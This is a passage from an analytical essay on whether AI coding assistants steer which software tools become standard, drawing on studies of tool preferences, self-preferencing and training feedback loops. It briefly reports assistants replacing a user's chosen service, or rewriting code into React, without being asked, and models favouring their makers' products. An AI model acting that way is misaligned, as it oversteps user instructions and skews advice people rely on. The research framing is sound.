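| Cloudflare Workers (runs code close to users) | 49% | 9% | Neither |
| Vercel Edge (runs code close to users) | 7% | 24% | Neither |
| Meilisearch (search) | 8% | 19% | Neither |

Each agent favoured the tool that its own maker had bought. Lack of awareness doesn't explain this, since Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28 percent of its answers about feature flags and Codex mentioned Bun in 73 percent of its answers about JavaScript. But the gap between the agents was 40 percentage points for Cloudflare Workers, which neither maker owns, so large differences can arise without ownership. Ong warns against reading the figures as evidence of deliberate steering, and the comparison for Bun rests on only 30 responses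 from each agent.

Advisers who push in opposite directions largely cancel out, so the preferences that different companies' assistants share matter more for the whole market than those that differ. Some preferences are widely shared. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from six developers to write programs for 30 purposes that need an outside service, such as sending email. For speech recognition, nearly 79 percent of the programs used Google's services. The figure was 98.6 percent for DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese model with no tie to Google.

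Zhang and colleagues found a median Gini coefficient of 0.80 across models and purposes. That is higher than in any of the Music Lab worlds, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the number of options differed.

### Established tools and newer ones

An assistant that always favours the incumbent would make a lock-in harder to break. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found such a preference in eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test, each model received 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library, which is a package of code that programmers reuse. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had passed 100,000 downloads. The reference solutions used only 34, so the low counts are weaker evidence of narrowness than the download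 figure suggests.

The models overused some libraries. In up to 45 percent of the tasks where a model used NumPy, a library for numerical work, the reference solution did not use it. The researchers had told the models to use an outside library, which might have encouraged this, but other instructions produced similar results.

The preference for older tools was clearest when a newer one was becoming more popular. When asked to write the first code for a web server, the models used Flask, released in 2010, in 88 percent of responses and FastAPI, released in 2018, in 9 percent. They used pandas, a library for handling tables of data, in 58 percent of the 525 tasks and never used its newer rival Polars. Both newer libraries had been gaining GitHub stars much faster than the older ones, though Twist and colleagues acknowledge that stars are an imperfect measure.

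The researchers also asked for programs where speed is essential, such as a trading platform. Python, which is easy to write but slow to run, was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model ever used Rust, which is designed for fast and reliable programs. When asked to rank languages for these projects, the models put the language they used most in first place in only 7 of the 40 cases. So a programmer who asks an assistant which language to use may end up with a different one than a programmer who lets the assistant write the code. The choices assistants make when writing code matter more as people delegate more of the work to them.

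The Claude models in the February 2026 study often favoured the newer tool. For testing JavaScript programs, they chose Vitest 101 times and the older Jest 7 times. Redux, long a standard way to keep track of a web page's data, was never their first choice in 88 responses, and they suggested it as an alternative twice. The shift was sharpest among tools that connect a JavaScript program to its database.

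| Model | Prisma (2019) | Drizzle (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 21% |
| Opus 4.5 | 40% | 60% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 100% |

Ong and Vikati attribute this to more recent training data, in which programmers write more about the newer tools. Three models are too few to confirm that, since they also differ in other ways. Each row also comes from a single project and at most 15 responses.

If the pattern is general, AI advice can help newcomers and weaken an existing lock-in, but it can also switch to favoring a different option when a developer releases a new model. Opus 4.6 might have given every programmer the same answer, but the advice would not have been consistent over the years it can take for a standard to form. In Arthur's walk, advice that stops early has much less effect.

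Agents working on established software use many more libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) covers 26,760 changes that agents proposed to software projects, and counts 3,988 different outside libraries in them. Much of this variety probably reflects choices people had already made, because an agent adding to a program usually has to work with what is there. An agent's own preferences have the most influence in new projects.

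### Where a lean comes from

Coding agents' tool preferences don't seem to come from their developers' instructions. Ong notes in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that the built-in instructions of Claude Code and Codex don't include any favourite frameworks. They direct the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code, which gives it no guidance in an empty project. Ong concludes that training data matters most, since a model learns to predict text and a tool that appears often in public code is a likely prediction.

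Popularity in public code can differ from popularity in the market. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gave Amazon 32 percent of the cloud computing market and Microsoft 23 percent. Amazon appeared in more than 30 percent of the cloud programs written by the seven models they studied, but Microsoft appeared in only 2 percent. Perhaps Microsoft's customers publish less of their code, or the model developers' selection of training data played a part. The researchers couldn't determine the cause because they had no access to the training data.

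Another source of preference is the developer's own business. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared ten models whose developers sell cloud services, or have close ties to a company that does, with three models whose developers have no such connection. For each of 20 kinds of service, they measured how much more often a model chose its own company's products than the three unconnected models did, which removes any preference that all models share. They tested both single requests for code and agents that built a ten-file project.

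| Model | Extra choices of its own company's services, single request | Extra choices, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI, with Microsoft) | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Below zero | 16.3 points |

Six of the ten models leaned significantly towards their own company in single requests. All seven that could work as agents leaned that way in that role, six of them significantly more than in single requests. Showing a model the documentation for rival services did not reliably reduce the lean. It cut Nova Pro's lean as an agent from 51 to 11 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13 to 20.

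The agents' first choice usually carried over to the rest of the project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's share of the later files was 90 percent, although those files did unrelated jobs and could have used any company. Catal and colleagues describe this as a possible path to lock-in, but a model that prefers Google in every file would produce the same figure even if its first choice had no effect. A standing preference explains the results for Qwen 3.6 Plus less well. It chose its developer, Alibaba, in only 4.5 percent of first files, but when it did, Alibaba's share of the later files was 78 percent. Using one company throughout a project can also be sensible, because it means one account and one bill.

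Catal and colleagues stress that they measured choices, not intentions. Google's training data may contain more examples of Google's services. The effect on the market is the same whether or not the preference is deliberate, but the remedy would be different.

Assistants sometimes replace a service the user has already chosen. Zhang and colleagues gave models programs to debug, translate or extend, and in 2 percent of more than 570,000 responses the model switched to another company's service without being asked. The models replaced Microsoft's services most often, and Google's were the most common replacement. In a smaller follow-up test, telling the models to be fair and objective made switching more common, while telling them to keep the named service cut it by about 20 percentage points. It is therefore easier for users to keep a service they have chosen than to get a balanced recommendation.

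Companies that sell software tools can also try to create a lean. Ong describes several methods:

- They write documentation in formats that AI models can read easily.
- They publish "skills", which are sets of rules that an agent loads before it starts work. Vercel's rules for writing web pages, for example, work with several companies' agents.
- They provide connections through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking agents to outside services.
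- They try to get into the guides that AI developers publish. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5 suggests a set of tools for building websites that includes Next.js, Tailwind and Zustand.

Some of these methods take only days, whereas getting into a model's training data takes months or years, so a company could start pushing its product while a market was still young. Nobody has shown how well each method works, though. Ong says Stripe took 91 percent of the payment category without publishing a skill, and suspects that its documentation and the many public examples of its use explain the result.

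Programmers can tell a coding agent which libraries they prefer by putting a file of instructions in the project. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) proposes a controlled experiment on whether such files reliably change which libraries agents add, and whether forbidding a library works better than naming a preferred one. If the files work, a company with thousands of programmers could override an agent's default preferences with a few lines of text.

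### Better code for popular tools

Assistants can also favour a tool without recommending it, by being better at using it. A programmer who ignores the assistant's recommendations still has a reason to choose the language or framework in which it makes fewer mistakes. Boris Cherny, the founding engineer of Claude Code, has said that his team built it with tools the model could already use well.

Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, whose title refers to the idea that the rich get richer. They asked five models to solve each of 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website of automatically marked programming exercises, in nine languages. They recorded how many of the 135,495 resulting programs passed on the first attempt.

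| Language | Popularity rank, June 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 80% | 42% |
| Java | 4 | 79% | 45% |
| Go | 7 | 77% | 39% |
| Rust | 13 | 71% | 24% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24% | 1% |
| Racket | Unranked | 21% | 2% |

Most of the failures in Erlang and Racket were programs that would not compile, which suggests the models had seen too little of these languages to learn their basic grammar. Gu and colleagues argue that a more capable model cannot make up for a language's unpopularity. Their figures support that for the rarest languages, but the best model's score in Go was within 3 points of its score in Python, and its score in Rust was within 9. The benefit of popularity seems to level off once a language has enough public code. In Arthur's model, returns that level off can let several technologies share the market. The language models tested date from 2024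 and 2025, and later ones may have narrowed the remaining gap.

Gu and colleagues asked three coding assistants to build 17 ordinary applications, such as a cinema booking system, using six combinations of frameworks. The researchers wrote no code and only passed error messages back. With established combinations, such as React with Express, the assistants usually succeeded within three attempts. With newer ones, such as SolidJS with Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked.

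Gu and colleagues also compared a mainstream, an intermediate and a niche approach to each of several other tasks, including a chat server and a data pipeline. The mainstream approaches typically needed one or two rounds of correction, and the niche ones five to ten. Popularity may not fully explain the difference, because newer frameworks may also be harder to set up or may change more often. Gu and colleagues accept that they can't separate AI's effect from the advantages that popular tools already had.

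In the adoption models, a recommendation that favours A pushes the market towards A. Assistants' better performance with popular tools is instead a form of increasing returns, because each new user adds public code that may improve the help later users get. This makes an early lead more valuable whichever tool has it. As in Arthur's walk, stronger returns also leave steady advice less time to take effect.

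### The training loop

The two channels could combine into a loop. Assistants would recommend a tool and use it well, so programmers would publish more code that contains it. The next models, trained on that code, would then recommend the tool more often and use it better. Ong thinks his data are consistent with such a loop but says he has not measured it from end to end. Gu and colleagues infer it from the gap in performance. The evidence is weakest on whether recommendations change what people adopt.

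Even if every link holds, the loop doesn't necessarily produce lock-in. Suppose 30 percent of programmers use whichever of two tools the assistant recommends, and the rest split evenly between them. If the assistant recommends each tool in proportion to its share of public code, any early lead fades and the market returns to an even split. If it always recommends the more common tool, the early leader keeps 65 percent of the market. In this example, the loop preserves a lead only if the assistant exaggerates differences in popularity.

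Models can exaggerate an option's lead through a setting called temperature, which controls how random their answers are. For example, a model that would pick A over B 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick A 66 percent of the time at 0.6. Twist and colleagues noticed that models with default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7 repeated the same few libraries more than those with a default of 1. Models can also underrepresent an option, as with Microsoft's cloud services, which were much rarer in the models' programs than in the market. Models probably don't simply follow the total amount of existing code either, since Drizzle displaced Prisma so quickly.

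The most direct test of a training loop, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), concerns beliefs instead of software. It starts with a mathematical model in which a group of people estimate an unknown number, each from their own imperfect measurements. In every round they tell an AI their estimate and how confident they are, and the AI combines the estimates and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion.

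Suppose there are 100 people, and that they and the AI each discount the other's confidence to 20 percent. The AI adds up 100 reports at 20 percent each, which gives it 20 times one person's confidence. Each person then takes 20 percent of that, which is four times the confidence they began with. The borrowed confidence quadruples on each round trip, while new measurements add only a fixed amount. Errors in the first few measurements soon outweigh everything that follows, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. In general, this happens when

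number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 people, lock-in takes only slightly more than 10 percent trust on each side. Below that threshold, the group finds the right answer. Qiu and colleagues note that trust may shrink as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

They then simulated the process with 100 AI agents playing people with opinions on topics such as population decline. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views, and they converged near one extreme on all four topics. The agents were copies of a small language model with instructions about how far to trust the authority, so the result shows that the mechanism can work in principle but is weak evidence about people.

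To look for the loop among people, Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with OpenAI's models over a year. If the loop exists, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. This happened for moral, political and religious ideas at all three version changes they could examine. Other measures of variety gave less consistent results. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and, on the main measure, rose among users of GPT-3.5.

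Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, since other things may have changed at the same time. A new model version might also narrow what people write about for reasons unrelated to training on their earlier messages. A comparable test for software would track each tool's share of newly published code before and after the release of a model that favours it, then check whether the next model favours it more.

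## Whether AI advice changes what gets adopted

The training loop works only if programmers adopt the tools that assistants recommend. The effect of their advice depends on how many people consult an assistant, how many follow its advice, and what those people would have chosen without it.

### How many people ask, and how many follow

More than 30,000 people answered the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. When they need an answer, 70 percent ask an AI and 83 percent search online, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Among those who use coding assistants, 73 percent use them every day. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures may not hold for all programmers.

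Agents also write the first draft of much new code. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), found that agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March (reported in Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub can't detect every agent, so the true share is probably higher. Agents have the most freedom to choose tools in new projects, and people also rely on them most there. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that projects with AI help in more than 80 percent of their commits (saved changes) were much more common among newer projects than older ones.

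Programmers have largely stopped asking one another for help in public. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted 986 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from a peak of about 207,000 in March 2014. AI is only part of the reason. By 2022, before ChatGPT's release at the end of that November, the monthly figure had already fallen by nearly half, to about 110,000. But Malo and colleagues cite research that found a further drop after the release, relative to comparable forums.

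Stack Overflow was also a shared source of advice, since a popular answer could steer everyone with the same question towards one library. But rival answers appeared on the same page, with votes and comments from other programmers. Someone who gets a private reply from an AI assistant that names one tool has less reason to compare it with others.

None of these figures measures how often people accept an assistant's choice of tool. In the Stack Overflow survey, 67 percent of people who program with AI use it to write code in areas they already know, where they probably have their own preferences. But someone who hands an agent a whole task may never think about which library it picks.

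Suppose 40 percent of people choosing a tool use an assistant, a quarter of those users have no preference and accept its choice, and it recommends A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. A tenth of adopters then follow the assistant. A 60 to 40 split gives a fifth of the push that always recommending A would, so the net push towards A is 2 percent, as in the example based on Arthur's walk. For software tools, researchers have measured how widely assistants are used and how consistently they recommend the same tool, though the share of pull requests that agents start is only a rough guide to the share of tool choices they make. The figure of a quarter is a guess, and doubling it would double the push.

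### Could AI hold back new tools?

The programmer Declan Chidlow argued in *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption* (vale.rocks, February 2025) that AI slows the spread of new technologies. AI developers stop collecting training data months before they release a model. When Chidlow was writing, the training data for Anthropic's latest models ended in April 2024. An assistant therefore gives poor help with a tool released after its data ends, and some programmers choose an older tool instead. Fewer people then write code and tutorials for the new tool, so the next model has less to learn from, and the new tool may never catch on.

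Chidlow also suspected that the built-in instructions of some chatbots favour particular tools. He described Claude rewriting his code to use React, a popular framework for web pages, when he had asked for plain web code. He tested this with only three requests to each of four chatbots.

A gap of this kind delays a new tool but doesn't necessarily exclude it. If the tool keeps attracting some users while it is missing from assistants' training data, the code those users write can enter the next model's training data. Claude quickly switched its preference from Prisma to Drizzle, which shows that an assistant can come to favor a newcomer. The tools most at risk are those that need many users quickly, such as a messaging format that is useless until other people adopt it.

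AI may also make it harder for new open-source tools to get established. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that when programmers use a library through AI, fewer of them deal directly with the people who make and document it. Many of those people rely on that contact to be rewarded for their work. Losing it would hurt an unknown project more than one that already has sponsors and a reputation.

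### Trends in languages and packages

If AI steers programmers towards certain tools, the effect should appear in what they use. The most discussed example is TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare the type of data each variable holds. According to InfoQ (2026), its use on GitHub rose by 66 percent in a year, and in August 2025 it overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most used language there, with 2.6 million contributors a month. Andrea Griffiths of GitHub attributes this to a "convenience loop", the part of the training loop in which programmers choose popular languages because AI works better with them.

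There is a plausible technical reason for the loop to favour TypeScript. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* explains that declaring a variable as text, for example, rules out every operation that doesn't apply to text, which leaves a model fewer ways to go wrong. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that AI wrote 25 to 45 percent of files, depending on the language, with the highest shares in languages that have strict rules about data types.

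TypeScript's rise has other possible causes. Popular frameworks such as Next.js now set up new projects in TypeScript by default, so many programmers would have started using it without AI. And if AI does make fewer mistakes in TypeScript, choosing it is sensible. The growth would then reflect a real advantage rather than a push from advice, although that advantage might grow with use.

More recent rankings don't settle whether AI advice changes what gets adopted. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, the ten most used languages were mostly the same as the year before, and Rust had risen to 12th. In the November 2026 TIOBE index, a monthly ranking of languages, Rust dropped out of the top ten. According to *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026), Dart entered the top 20 for the first time because of the success of Flutter, a framework for mobile apps. So newcomers can still rise, but Rust moved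 in opposite directions in the two rankings.

Raw counts are even less informative, because a tool can gain users while losing market share if total activity is growing quickly. Rojas reports that programmers and their agents made 34.3 billion commits on GitHub in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before.

*ADK Arena* (2026) compares 51 frameworks for building AI agents, a product category that has grown up alongside AI assistants, and finds that the top five receive more than 93 percent of downloads. LangChain alone has 233 million a month. We can't tell from the 93 percent figure whether AI advice increased the concentration, because Music Lab's song markets also became very unequal without any AI. To find out, one would have to compare the category with older ones at the same age. Downloads also include automatic installations by other packages, which partly explain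 why Anthropic's toolkit ranks second.

A trend is stronger evidence when researchers can compare it with a similar market that AI did not affect. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) compares contributions to Python and R packages before and after GitHub launched its Copilot assistant in October 2021. Copilot supported Python but not R, another language used to analyse data, and R programmers had no mainstream AI help until ChatGPT arrived about a year after the launch. The same design could test whether beginners moved from R to Python, but the paper measures contributions to existing packages.

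### Programmers who gained or lost an assistant

Studies of individual programmers suggest that AI widens the range of technologies they use. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) followed 5,346 GitHub users from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared those who had started using Claude Code with those who would start later. Claude Code adds a label to the commits it helps write, so Quispe and Xu could identify the month each programmer first used it publicly.

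| | Before adoption | Increase in the month of adoption | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages used in the month | 0.90 | +2.53 | +1.23 | +0.69 |
| Languages new to the person | 0.31 | +1.19 | +0.13 | None |

The increase in languages used faded towards zero in the second half of the following year.

Quispe and Xu attribute the increase to agents reducing the effort needed to start using an unfamiliar language. Suppose a Rust project would be worth 10 points to a Python programmer, but learning enough Rust to write it would take 15 points of effort. A chatbot that suggests snippets helps little, because the programmer can't judge them or fit them together. If an agent can write the code, and directing and checking it takes 8 points of effort, the project becomes worthwhile. The gain should be greatest for people who know few languages, and specialists did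 start using two to three times as many new languages as generalists who had been equally active.

However, people chose when to start using Claude Code. Quispe and Xu warn that someone may install it because they have already decided to build something in an unfamiliar language.

The way the study dates adoption also inflates the language count for the first month. The average of 0.9 languages includes months when people published no code. In months when they did, they used 2.9 languages on average, so they published code in only about three months out of ten. But the study dates adoption by a commit, so everyone published something in their adoption month, and 77 percent of those first commits contained code in at least one programming language. If adoption months were otherwise ordinary active months, the average would be between 2.2 and 2.9 languages, an increase of 1.3 to 2.0 without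 any effect from AI.

*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) shows the same problem with simulated data on scientists. Dating adoption by the first detected use creates a spike in that month even when AI has no effect. The simulated spike disappears a month later, whereas the increase among Claude Code users lasted several months. This is some evidence for a real effect, although programmers often work in bursts that could also last a few months. When Quispe and Xu counted only commits made without Claude, the first-month increase was still 1.66 languages, so Claude's own output doesn't explain the whole increase, but a period of unusually high activity might still explain it.

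Losing access gives cleaner evidence, because the programmers did not choose the timing. In 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. During the ban, use of programming languages that were new to the user fell by 8.4 percent in Italy relative to the other two countries. ChatGPT had helped most with languages that were complex, poorly documented or changing quickly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI mainly pushed people towards well-documented tools.

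This is only one ban in one country, and anything else that affected Italian programmers that month would distort the comparison. Bonabi and colleagues discuss a shorter study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which compared the four days before it with the four days after and found no overall effect on output. Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short, because programmers plan, write, test and revise over longer periods.

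*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found a similar pattern in software libraries. Its estimates imply that American programmers, at the rate they used AI at the end of 2024, tried 2.2 percent more new libraries and 3.5 percent more new combinations of libraries than they would have without it. These estimates are based on an association, and the effect is small.

All these studies measure variety within each person's work, which can grow while the market becomes more uniform. Suppose a hundred people use only Python, a hundred use only Java, and an agent leads all of them to add TypeScript. Each person now uses twice as many languages, but TypeScript is the only one they all share. To find out whether AI narrows the market, researchers would have to track which languages people added, not just how many.

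### Agents and unfamiliar tools

AI has become better at helping with unfamiliar tools since Chidlow wrote. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (2026), Simon Willison, an experienced programmer, reports that coding agents worked well with tools he had only just written, as long as he first told them to read the instructions. In an existing project, they could learn a private library from the code already there, then test and correct their own work. He had expected agents to favour established tools because they worked best with them.

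This is the experience of one expert who knew which tools he wanted. It weakens the claim that agents support new tools poorly, at least when the agent is good and the documentation is clear. Willison treats what agents recommend as a separate question. A programmer who has never heard of a new tool won't tell an agent to read the tool's documentation, so the agent's default recommendation still matters. The training loop would then work mostly through which tools agents choose and less through how well they use each one.

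### Cheaper switching

An agent that can learn an unfamiliar library can also move a project to it. It reads the old program, replaces each use of the old library with its equivalent in the new one, runs the tests and fixes whatever breaks. A programmer would otherwise have to learn the new library and edit every affected file. Agents only recently became good enough for this kind of work. Quispe and Xu note that the best model in late 2023 fixed about 2 percent of a set of real problems from GitHub projects, and that the best one in May 2025 fixed more than 70 percent of a version of the set that people had checked.

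Rewriting code is only part of the switching cost. Malo and colleagues list the costs a company faces when it builds its own replacement for a product. In simplified form:

cost of replacing = writing + checking + moving over + running and maintenance + expected cost of failures

Agents clearly reduce the cost of writing code. Malo and colleagues leave open whether they also reduce the costs of checking, maintenance and failures. For a hospital's records system, those costs may be far larger than the cost of writing the code.

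The evidence on whether companies build software instead of buying it is mixed. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses, in which 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Yet purchased software gained a larger share of American investment, and installations of the commercial products that Malo and colleagues tracked grew. The survey doesn't show how much spending companies avoided or whether their own versions worked well. It also provides little evidence of how often agents help companies escape existing lock-in, because skipping a purchase is easier than leaving a system they have used for years.

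Lower switching costs don't remove network effects. In the earlier example of a new standard worth 1.5 times as much as the old one, a switching cost of half the old standard's value meant that 60 percent of the others had to switch at the same time. If agents cut the cost to a tenth of that value, the threshold falls to 44 percent, but even free switching would leave it at 40 percent. Agents can therefore do more to weaken a lock-in that rests on old code and retraining than one that rests on other people's choices.

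Easier switching also lets people reconsider more often, which makes continuing advice more powerful. In the earlier urn example with a logistic influence curve (b = 3), people choose only once and A starts with 7 percent of the market. If an adviser steers 20 percent of new adopters to A, the market has to grow about seventyfold before A reaches half, because the other 80 percent favour the leader by more than its market share. When A has 30 percent of the market, for example, only 23 percent of them choose it. If the market instead stays the same size and people choose again at regular intervals, the same equation applies, with each complete round of choices counting as one unit of the natural logarithm of growth. The natural logarithm of 70 is about 4.2, so A reaches half in a little over four years if people choose again once a year on average, and in about 21 years if they do so every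 five years.

If switching were easy, a lead created by early advice would be easier to undo, but an assistant with a steady preference would also have more chances to influence each person. The assistant might even make the switch itself, deciding when it is worthwhile and what to switch to.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The developer of a widely used assistant could test directly whether the assistant's advice affects which tools become standard. The experiment would need many new categories of tool, each with two options that do the same job about equally well and no clear leader. Agent frameworks would be a poor choice now because five of them already get almost all the downloads.

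1. In each category, the developer picks one of the two options at random.
2. For six months, the assistant suggests that option to everyone who asks for a tool without naming one.
3. The assistant then goes back to suggesting both options equally often.
4. For another two years, researchers record which option new projects choose, including projects by people who don't use the assistant.

The coin toss matters because in any one category an option may pull ahead by luck or merit. If the favoured options win much more than half of the contests, neither luck nor merit can explain it. New projects are a better measure than total use, which would still include everyone who followed the advice while it lasted.

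| What new projects choose, on average across categories | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The favoured option never rises above half | People don't follow the advice |
| It rises, then returns to half as soon as the suggestion stops | People follow the advice, but its effect on popularity doesn't influence others |
| It rises, then declines slowly | Popularity attracts new users, but too weakly to preserve the lead |
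| It rises and stays high or keeps rising | The advice has helped select a lasting standard |

Randomising users within a single category would be easier but would answer a narrower question, because people who got different suggestions would still share code and see the same popularity counts, so their choices would affect one another. The trial could still measure how often people accept the assistant's choice, which is the number missing from the calculation of how strongly assistants influence users' choices. A developer could get that number within weeks by checking which tool remained in each project a month later.

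Like the laboratory version proposed earlier, the full experiment would need about 50 contests if the net push were only 2 percent, and fewer if it were stronger. Rival assistants might recommend the other option, so researchers would have to record their advice too. The suggestion might also continue after it was meant to end, because code published during the first six months could enter the next model's training data and make that model favour the same option. Researchers could count this as part of the effect and measure it by testing each new model, or they could exclude the code from training in half of the categories to see how much this feedback contributes.

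The experiment would also affect people who had not agreed to take part. Users who asked for the best tool would get one chosen at random, which is defensible only if the options are close in quality. The tools' makers have more at stake, because a successful experiment would take customers from half of them. The experimenters would need to tell them beforehand, and some might refuse.

Without such an experiment, researchers could look at cases where a new model favors a different tool from its predecessor, and compare the two tools' shares of new projects just before and just after the release. Chidlow similarly suggested comparing changes in assistants' built-in instructions with trends in package downloads, but warned that many other influences on downloads might hide the effect. The experiments that planted GitHub stars and downloads had a similar problem. A release also tends to coincide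 with news that both tools' users read, and the new model may favor a tool because programmers were already switching to it. To separate these influences from the model's own effect, researchers would have to combine many releases and check whether the tools' shares were already moving before each one.

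## Practices and institutions: when the thing adopted is a rule

Institutions, meaning shared rules and the organisations that apply them, can preserve an early choice for longer than most products can. A programmer who regrets choosing a software library can often replace it alone, perhaps with an agent's help, but a town that regrets a by-law, or a country that regrets an article of its constitution, has to persuade enough people to change it. People have begun to ask AI assistants for help writing such rules.

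### Why a rule in force becomes harder to leave

The economist Douglass North argued in 1990 that institutions have all the sources of increasing returns that Arthur had found in technology, and Pierson extended the argument to politics. To start a national pension scheme, for example, a government has to register every worker and set up offices. Officials and accountants then learn the scheme's rules, and employers build their payroll systems around them. Workers who expect the scheme to continue save less for themselves, which gives them a strong reason to vote for keeping it.

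Douglass North used path dependence to explain why poor countries don't simply copy the institutions of rich ones. People learn the skills that existing rules reward, so if the rules reward piracy, they learn piracy. Institutions also depend on one another. A country that copied another's company law, for example, would get little benefit from it without courts and accountants able to apply it.

Organisations often last a long time. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled about 1 percent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years. Long life is only weak evidence of increasing returns, though, because members may have kept wanting what these groups offered.

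### How politics differs from a market

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the owner of a better technology can profit by promoting it. Pierson answers that this doesn't apply to institutions, because nobody can patent a better constitution and charge for its benefits. Rules have no price that would show how well they work, and people who dislike them can't easily switch to others.

Politicians also have little reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that arrive after they leave office. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term shortfall in Social Security, the American state pension. Stockman declined to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

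Lawmakers often deliberately make rules hard to repeal because they expect their rivals to win power eventually. Suppose that 51 of 100 legislators vote for a rule that only a two-thirds majority can repeal. Persuading one supporter to vote against it would have produced a tie and blocked the rule. Repealing it takes 67 votes, so 18 supporters would have to change sides. Advice is therefore far more effective before the first vote than after it.

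Power is a source of increasing returns missing from Arthur's list. A party that wins narrowly can rewrite the election rules or move public money to its supporters, which makes its next victory easier.

Governments can also make everyone switch at once, which markets can't. Britain's move to metric units and Sweden's change of driving side worked this way. Pierson thinks such cases are a poor guide to harder reforms, because switching to metric was a small burden for each person and the main problem was getting everyone to do it together.

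Other political scientists object that this account makes institutions look too rigid. Reformers who can't abolish a rule may add new rules beside it (layering) or direct an existing organisation to a new purpose (conversion). After several decades, an institution may have kept little besides its name. To judge how long early advice lasted, one therefore has to follow each provision separately.

### One adviser and five central banks

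Edwin Kemmerer, an economics professor at Princeton, was the best known of the "money doctors", foreign experts who advised governments on their currencies. In the 1920s and early 1930s he designed central banks for five Andean countries. *Money Doctors and Latin American Central Banks* (Flores Zendejas, 2021) compares the resulting laws.

| Country | Date of the law | Minimum reserves, as a share of notes and deposits | Length of the bank's charter |
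|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | July 1923 | 60% | 20 years |
| Chile | August 1925 | 50% | 50 years |
| Ecuador | March 1927 | 50% | 50 years |
| Bolivia | July 1928 | 50% | 50 years |
| Peru | April 1931 | 50% | 30 years |

All five laws gave the central bank the sole right to issue banknotes and capped its lending to the government at 20 to 30 percent of its capital. Each country also adopted the gold-exchange standard, under which the central bank kept the currency at a fixed value in gold and held reserves in gold or currencies convertible into gold. Separate laws set up an office to supervise commercial banks.

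Kemmerer adapted the boards to local politics. According to *Kemmerer Lives!* (2023), a history of the five boards, Ecuador's law gave separate seats to business groups in Quito and in the rival port of Guayaquil, and Bolivia's gave one to the mining industry. Chile's board included a trade union representative, probably because the unions there supported a central bank that would fight inflation. Kemmerer then used labor representation in Ecuador and, in a weaker form, in Peru, where the government was to appoint someone sympathetic to workers.

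Kemmerer's advice also spread through people who had worked with him. A former student, William Cumberland, influenced the design of Peru's first reserve bank in 1922, which Kemmerer replaced nine years later. Enrique Martínez Sobral, who had taken part in the missions to Chile and Mexico, put Guatemala's central bank into law in 1926. Stephenson's associates had carried his track gauge to new railways in the same way.

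Governments had their own reasons to accept the advice. Drake, in *The Money Doctor in the Andes*, attributes its success largely to domestic groups that expected it to control inflation and attract foreign capital. At first, inflation did fall and governments sold bonds in New York and London. Kemmerer is an imperfect parallel for an AI assistant because a country that ignored him risked losing access to loans, while a town that rejects a chatbot's draft faces no penalty.

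### What lasted and what did not

The gold rules failed first. Export earnings collapsed after 1929, and gold flowed out. The central banks raised interest rates to keep it, which restricted lending just as businesses needed credit. Representatives of several of the banks met in Lima in December 1931, less than three months after Britain had left gold, and declared that they would stay on it. A British observer thought they really wanted more American loans. Within months their countries had given up the gold standard.

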